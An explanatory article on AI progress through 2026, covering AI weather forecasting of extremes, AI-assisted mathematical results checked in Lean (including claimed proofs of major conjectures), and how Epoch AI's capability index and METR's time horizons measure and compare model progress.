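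Two studies from 2026 dispute that this makes AI models worse at forecasting records. One problem is that researchers miss false alarms if they examine only days on which a record fell. A model that predicts a record every day then looks perfect, and a more cautious one looks bad.

The other problem is that training on squared error makes GraphCast's forecasts of extremes too mild. This bias is predictable, so forecasters can correct it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same kind of statistical correction to the AI and physical models before scoring them. GraphCast then beat ECMWF's single physical forecast on every variable, type of record and forecast length in the study. Its raw output had understated the records, but it contained better information than the physical forecast about when and where they would happen.

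Ensembles are a more direct test because they don't have to produce an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land worldwide. The AI ensembles missed far fewer heat records, and the chances they gave for extreme heat matched how often it occurred. AI models further trained on ECMWF's operational data were also well ahead when checked against weather stations instead of a reconstructed grid. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI models generally fail to predict records, though it covers only heat. Zhang and colleagues' result still matters to anyone who uses a single AI forecast without correcting it.

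A low error also doesn't guarantee that the parts of a forecast are physically consistent with each other. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) applied 25 physical checks to six AI models and one American physical model during extreme weather. Models with similar errors in temperature or wind could differ greatly in how well they reproduced an event's physical structure. FengWu was the strongest model for heatwaves, but not on every check for cold spells.

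### Public data and an agreed measure of error

Protein and weather researchers had spent decades building the large, carefully checked public datasets that deep learning needed, and each field had agreed on how to measure error long before the AI systems arrived. New protein structures and each day's weather also keep providing new test cases.

Deep learning has been less successful at predicting the structure of RNA, a chain molecule like a protein. Teams have applied much the same methods to it, but laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures. In 2024, deep learning did no better on RNA than traditional methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known. RNA may also be inherently harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of data is the more likely cause.

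Predictions for drug molecules should provide a clearer test of that explanation. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 combinations of proteins and small molecules within five years. If data is the main obstacle, predictions for unfamiliar drugs should improve sharply as those measurements come in.

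## Mathematics, from school problems to open conjectures

In 2021, the best language models solved about 7% of a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In 2026, AI systems settled conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. Conjectures have no answer key or laboratory measurement to check against, so a claimed solution holds only if every step of the argument is correct.

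### The MATH dataset and its forecasters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced 12,500 competition problems, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. In one, the solver must count the different pairs that can be chosen from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. There is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. A program marks a response right only if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

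The best early score was 6.9%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got about 90%. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the dataset, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% in mid-2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the later forecasts startlingly high.

Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, almost what the forecasters had expected for 2025. Google built Minerva by further training a language model on scientific papers and web pages full of formulas. Minerva wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt it scored 33.6%, so voting explains part of the surprise, but the single-attempt score was still more than twice the forecast for 2022. One forecaster later complained that the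 forecasting site had limited how much uncertainty people could express, but thought 50.3% would probably have been above their range anyway.

Barnett (2021) put a similar question to the forecasting site Metaculus in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Metaculus users could watch the scores rise before making their final estimate of 95% for the end of 2024, which was very close to the actual result of 94.8%. The problems had been online for years, so contamination may have contributed to the later scores.

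### New problems every year

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) largely avoids contamination because it sets six new problems every July. Contestants, who must be under 20, write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the programs took up to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language, finished within the contest's time limit and scored 35, according to Google DeepMind (2025). An OpenAI model also scored 35.

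At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks of 42, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. Four other models also got full marks when the investor Deedy Das gave them the problems, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, so Olympiad scores no longer distinguish the leading models.

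| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best model at launch | MATH | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | Minerva | MATH | 50.3% |
| 2024 | Best model by the end of the year | MATH | 94.8% |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | IMO | 28 of 42 |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | IMO | 35 of 42 |
| July 2026 | Huawei's Celia, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | IMO | 42 of 42 |
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% |
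| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 97.6% |

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder. Mathematicians write the problems, other mathematicians review them, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems secret. Every answer is a number or another object that a program can check, and must be nearly impossible to guess. In one public sample, the solver has to find a polynomial of degree 19 that meets several conditions, then compute its value at 19, which has 25 digits. Tier 4, the hardest part, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks.

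The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that by September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in Tier 4 of FrontierMath at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and answers, though Epoch AI holds some back. A larger limitation is that FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can get full credit by relying on a pattern it hasn't proved, which wouldn't be enough to settle an open conjecture.

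### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, gives a tiny example:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

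The statement comes after the first colon and the proof after "by". "Sorry" is a placeholder for an unwritten proof. It closes any goal, even a false one, so a finished proof must not depend on it.

To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, Lean needs only definitions. It builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and defines addition with two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + next(b) = next(a + b). Since 2 is next(1) and 1 is next(0), the proof goes

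2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4

Each equality applies one rule. A small program called the kernel checks steps of this kind, and a proof of a deep theorem consists of a vast number of them. The check does not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how convincing it sounds.

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though no one could prove it.

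Buzzard therefore asks four questions about any such claim: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The answers can be hard to get. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions needed to state the theorem took about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met no one who claimed to have checked all of them. OpenAI published 722 papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

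Bugs in the kernel are a smaller worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found several in 2026, in Lean and in other checkers. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner built con-leche, a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false proof. After such checks, a hidden mistake in the argument is much less likely than in an ordinary published paper. Three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code, have been withdrawn because of a sign error.

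### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart when their coordinates differ by 1 and 8, or by 4 and 7, since 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. The differences can come in either order and with any signs, so a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, giving about 8n pairs among n points. Larger grids allow better choices than 65. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can reach n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.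 The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Its construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, with a fixed δ above zero (OpenAI, 2026). The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny at any ordinary size, because n must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹ for n^0.014 to double. It still disproves the conjecture, which required δ to shrink toward zero as n grows.

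The grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but it was a surprise that they applied to points in a plane.

OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős's problems to test the model, and the model found the proof. Alon, Bloom and other mathematicians checked it and wrote a shorter, slightly more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) then formalized the argument in 14,831 lines of Lean, taking two earlier theorems as given. The true rate of growth is still unknown and could be anywhere between n^1.014 and n^(4/3) (Senger, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*,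 2026).

### Three inputs with the same output

The Jacobian counterexample is the easiest of the year's major results to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, the polynomial map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the inverse (x, y) → (x − y², y).

A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero, the map doesn't flatten the region, so nearby inputs give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, so no two inputs anywhere could share an output.

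Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a map of three numbers that breaks this rule. With u = 1 + xy, its three outputs are

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. At (0, 0, −1/4), the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2, and the outputs are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −1.5 + 4.875 − 3.375 = 0, and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives these outputs. Since different inputs give the same outputs, the map has no inverse.

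Mathematicians worked out afterwards why such a map exists. Take the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). It is a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor:

- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

Someone who sees only the product can't tell which pair it came from. But if they know that the linear factor is close to x − 1, and the product has roots 1.01, 2.02 and 2.99, then the linear factor must be x − 1.01. Multiplication is therefore reversible among nearby pairs but not overall, which is the combination the conjecture ruled out.

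Turning this into a counterexample requires two equations, which reduce the space of the two factors' five coefficients to three dimensions. One equation stops the factors from sharing a root, and the other fixes a coefficient of the product, leaving three numbers as the output. The resulting curved space also has to match ordinary three-dimensional space using only polynomials. It does, though Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why. He also counts 1,299 coefficients that must vanish for the determinant to be constant, which makes it very unlikely that anyone would find the map by brute force.

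Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map on 20 July 2026. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof checker. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and still open in two.

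### Waves and needles

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is about how waves focus. If a ring of ripples moves inwards, the water piles up at the centre for an instant and then spreads out again. Roughly, the conjecture is that strong focusing is always this brief, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its worst.

A flat region can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have as little area as you like. According to the Kakeya conjecture, any set that contains such needles must have full dimension, so it can't be as thin as a curve in the plane or a surface in space. The conjecture is connected to the behavior of waves because parts of a wave travel along narrow tubes. If tubes pointing in many directions could overlap too much, the wave would stay focused for too long.

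Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the local smoothing conjecture for two-dimensional waves in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October 2026, which also settles Kakeya in every dimension, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. The key was a new auxiliary equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

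OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data". People's main job was to make sense of them after the proofs were written, and OpenAI says it asked outside experts to organise groups to do this.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, or 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x stays below (√x × ln x) / (8π) once x passes a few thousand. For a million, that limit is about 550. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex values of s. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s that makes the function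 zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

Within a few months, AI systems made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version in which the real parts of all the zeros are below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that experts had already worked through that proof.

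On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. It also covers a generalisation to a family of related functions. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after running checks that answer Buzzard's four questions:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where number theorists had vetted it.
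- Dozens of people compiled the code.
- Two programs confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche.

The hypothesis is true, and there is no reasonable doubt left about that.

Alpöge guided Claude's search, starting it in a simpler setting and then moving it to another where two ideas might combine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided than the local smoothing result, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more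 famous.

| Month, 2026 | Result | People's part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Chose the problems, shortened the proof | Outside mathematicians, then Lean |
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Prompted the question | Direct calculation, Isabelle, Lean |
| October | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture | Organised the study of the result | Lean |
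| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Guided the search for months | Lean and several separate checkers |

### Open problems and unread proofs

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Grigori Perelman settled another, the Poincaré conjecture, in the early 2000s. In September 2026, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In early December, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of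 the Yang–Mills problem were still open.

Progress on elliptic curves has been less dramatic. These are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point leads to another solution in fractions, x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, and repeating the process gives infinitely many. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions of this kind needed to generate the rest. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's report treats this as an example of AI's current limits, because the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and no one knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

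Some mathematicians made a similar point about the unit distance result. In *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts added that a proof that Erdős was right would have been richer than a counterexample, since it would probably have needed new insights. That was a fair assessment in May, but it fits the later results less well. Local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis needed proofs rather than counterexamples, and number theorists expect to find new ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

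Those ideas will be hard to extract. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the distilling to take years. A month earlier, seven mathematicians who work with Lean had warned against formalising everything as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that a coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, but that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

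## Putting all of AI progress on one scale

No single test can measure how far AI has come since 2019. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and a test hard enough for current models is too hard to show differences between older ones. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score about zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-3 was much better.

Two groups have tried to track AI progress over a longer period. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI's index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons double every few months, so its chart curves sharply upward.

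### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Suppose one student scores 60% on a hard exam and another scores 80% on an easy one. If enough other students took both exams, their results show how much harder the first one was, and the two scores become comparable. Item response theory is the statistical method for doing this, and educational testers developed it for students who sit different papers. Epoch AI treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams:

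expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty, measured on the same scale, and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The formula has the same form as the Elo rating formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

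Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a coding test, and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

| Model's capability | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For a model at 150, the exponent for WeirdML is 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.37)) is 59%. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only within a narrow band. It also makes progress look sudden. A 13-point gain can take a model from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, while a gain of the same size on WeirdML would take a model only from about 37% to 63%. How fast scores rise on a single benchmark therefore depends partly on how its designers spread the difficulty of its questions.

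A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

Many sets of values fit equally well, though. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI picks one set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

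| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130, by definition |
| December 2024 | o1 | 141 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 144 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150, by definition |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

(The scores for GPT-4, o1 and o3 come from an older version of the calculation. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.)

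An ECI score is easier to interpret alongside results on specific benchmarks. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems but only 1% of a set of AIME practice problems. GPT-5 solved 87% of those practice problems and 25% of the problems in the lower tiers of FrontierMath.

Giving each model a single number assumes that models which are better at one thing are better at everything, which is roughly true. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. The errors follow a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ECI predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A model from a company that concentrates on programming can therefore have the same ECI as a model from one that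 concentrates on images.

In the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the index has risen faster since companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above even this faster trend.

### How METR times people and fits a curve

METR's suite consists of software tasks. The easiest take a person seconds, and others involve writing a function or training a small classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. People and models get the same instructions and submit their answers in the same way, and the same program marks both. METR typically times about four engineers on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If three engineers need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the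 geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70.

For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable human attempts and used an expert's estimate of the time instead. The longest tasks are the least likely to have been timed. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The larger suite included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

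Each model then attempts every task several times without help. How long the model itself takes doesn't matter. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are fitted constants. The logarithm counts doublings from one minute, so it is 4 for a 16-minute task and 5 for a 32-minute task. If a = 5 and b = 1, the model's chance of success is 73% on a 16-minute task, 50% on a 32-minute task and 27% on a 64-minute task. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which a − b × log₂ t is zero, which is 2^(a/b), or 32 minutes in this example. The 80% horizon on the same curve is about 12 minutes.

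A 50% horizon of 32 minutes mostly means that a model reliably completes about half the tasks that take a person that long and consistently fails the rest, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve. The 32 minutes is the time a person needs, not how long the model works before stopping, and the model still fails some tasks that take a person five minutes.

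### From two seconds to a working week

| Released | Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
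| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | |

When METR first published the chart in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The larger task suite of January 2026 gave the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

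People who work with the chart have underestimated how fast horizons would grow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Extending the old trend would have given less than 20. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, because the model could already do most of the tasks in the suite. With too few failures to measure the horizon accurately, the upper end of the interval is 66 hours.

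METR responded with a new set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old suite, and more open-ended tasks, some requiring judgement, on which models still do worse than people. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

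The working-week estimate is much less certain than the one-hour estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The times for the longest new tasks are estimates of how long people would need, because few engineers will spend a week on a timed test. The full title of METR's update says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The doubling time is better supported because it is based on many models, not only the latest.

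### The same picture on two axes

These two charts are nearly the same, although one looks like steady improvement and the other like an explosion. METR's formula is Epoch AI's with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in place of the task's difficulty. A model's ability, a/b in METR's formula, is the logarithm of its horizon. So if the two groups are measuring much the same ability, Epoch AI's index should rise in a straight line whenever METR's horizon grows exponentially.

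*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this on models that had both kinds of score. A straight line fitted the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). In the paper's units, the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58). On the ECI scale used here, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points.

The line also works reasonably well for models that came out later. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. GPT-6 Astra's index is 19 points higher, or a little over four doublings, so its horizon should be about 57 hours. METR's estimate, from different tasks, was about a working week. This agreement is good evidence that the two methods track the same thing. It doesn't show whether that thing is growing steadily or exponentially, since the same progress is a straight line when measured by the index and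 an exponential curve when measured in hours.

To choose between the two pictures, researchers would need a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of improvement. On a thermometer, whether Celsius or Fahrenheit, a rise from 10 to 15 degrees is the same change in temperature as a rise from 15 to 20. AI capability has no such scale, and the steps from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 show why that matters.

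Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If an hour of horizon is always worth the same amount of capability, those two and a half months brought a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone who used both models would agree. Counted in doublings, there were about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 and a little over one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which sounds far more sensible. (The two models' intervals also overlap, so the real difference could be much smaller.)

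Counting doublings of a model's time horizon is a more plausible way to measure progress, but it isn't the right one either. METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to days, and solving a few more of them multiplies a model's horizon, however long it already is. The exponential trend comes partly from this wide range. Someone who hires by the hour may also care about hours rather than doublings.

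How much an improvement matters also depends on the job. A program that lands aircraft is useless until it almost never fails, while one that proposes new drugs could be very valuable even if only one suggestion in a hundred works. The same rise in a test score could therefore be trivial for one and decisive for the other. This is mostly not a problem for Elo ratings in Go and chess, because being good at those games mostly means winning them, but a 177-point Elo lead doesn't represent the same amount of progress in video generation as in chess.

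### The curve behind the index

Epoch AI's index doesn't express capability in hours, but its distances, like those on a time horizon scale, depend on an assumption. In this case, the assumption is the S-shape of the formula. With a slope of 1, a model gains one unit of capability when its benchmark score rises from 50% to 73%, another from 73% to 88%, and another from 88% to 95%. The scores don't show that these steps are equally large, or that a step on a programming test is as large as one on a general knowledge test. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same scores about as well and give different distances.

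It would rarely change the order of the models. Each model's ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its rank, so the chart mostly shows which model beats which.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) offers a small test of how much the choice of curve affects time horizons. The study fitted two curves to models' results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One was METR's curve, and in the other the chance of success falls exponentially as human time increases. Both gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude, though such horizons can still differ several-fold.

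### Whether the tests produced the bend of 2024

Both charts turn upwards in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence that AI sped up. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard enough to challenge current models and easy enough to show differences between them. If the newer tests happened to measure the skills that had just begun to improve fastest, the index and the horizon would both turn upwards even if AI in general had not accelerated.

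The slopes and difficulties in Epoch AI's formula are meant to correct for changes in the tests, but they do so only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted. Otherwise, a run of new benchmarks that exaggerate the differences between recent models would look like faster progress.

METR's records show that the choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. But the old suite also showed progress speeding up, with horizons doubling every 109 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period. The two suites share most of their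 tasks, so the speedup could still be an artifact of those tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted poorly, and the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

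WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained models for such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

The three measures that show a speed-up aren't fully independent, since the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Even so, accidents of test design probably don't explain all of the speed-up, because it coincides with a known change in how companies train models and appears in METR's tasks as well as in exams that other people wrote. Progress probably did speed up on problems with checkable answers. There is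 little evidence either way about other kinds of work, and the WeirdML results suggest that the speed-up didn't extend even to all kinds of programming.

The faster pace has also lasted. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still almost exactly tenfold a year.

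### Is a ten-minute task harder than a three-minute one?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept the rest of the method but let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time increases.

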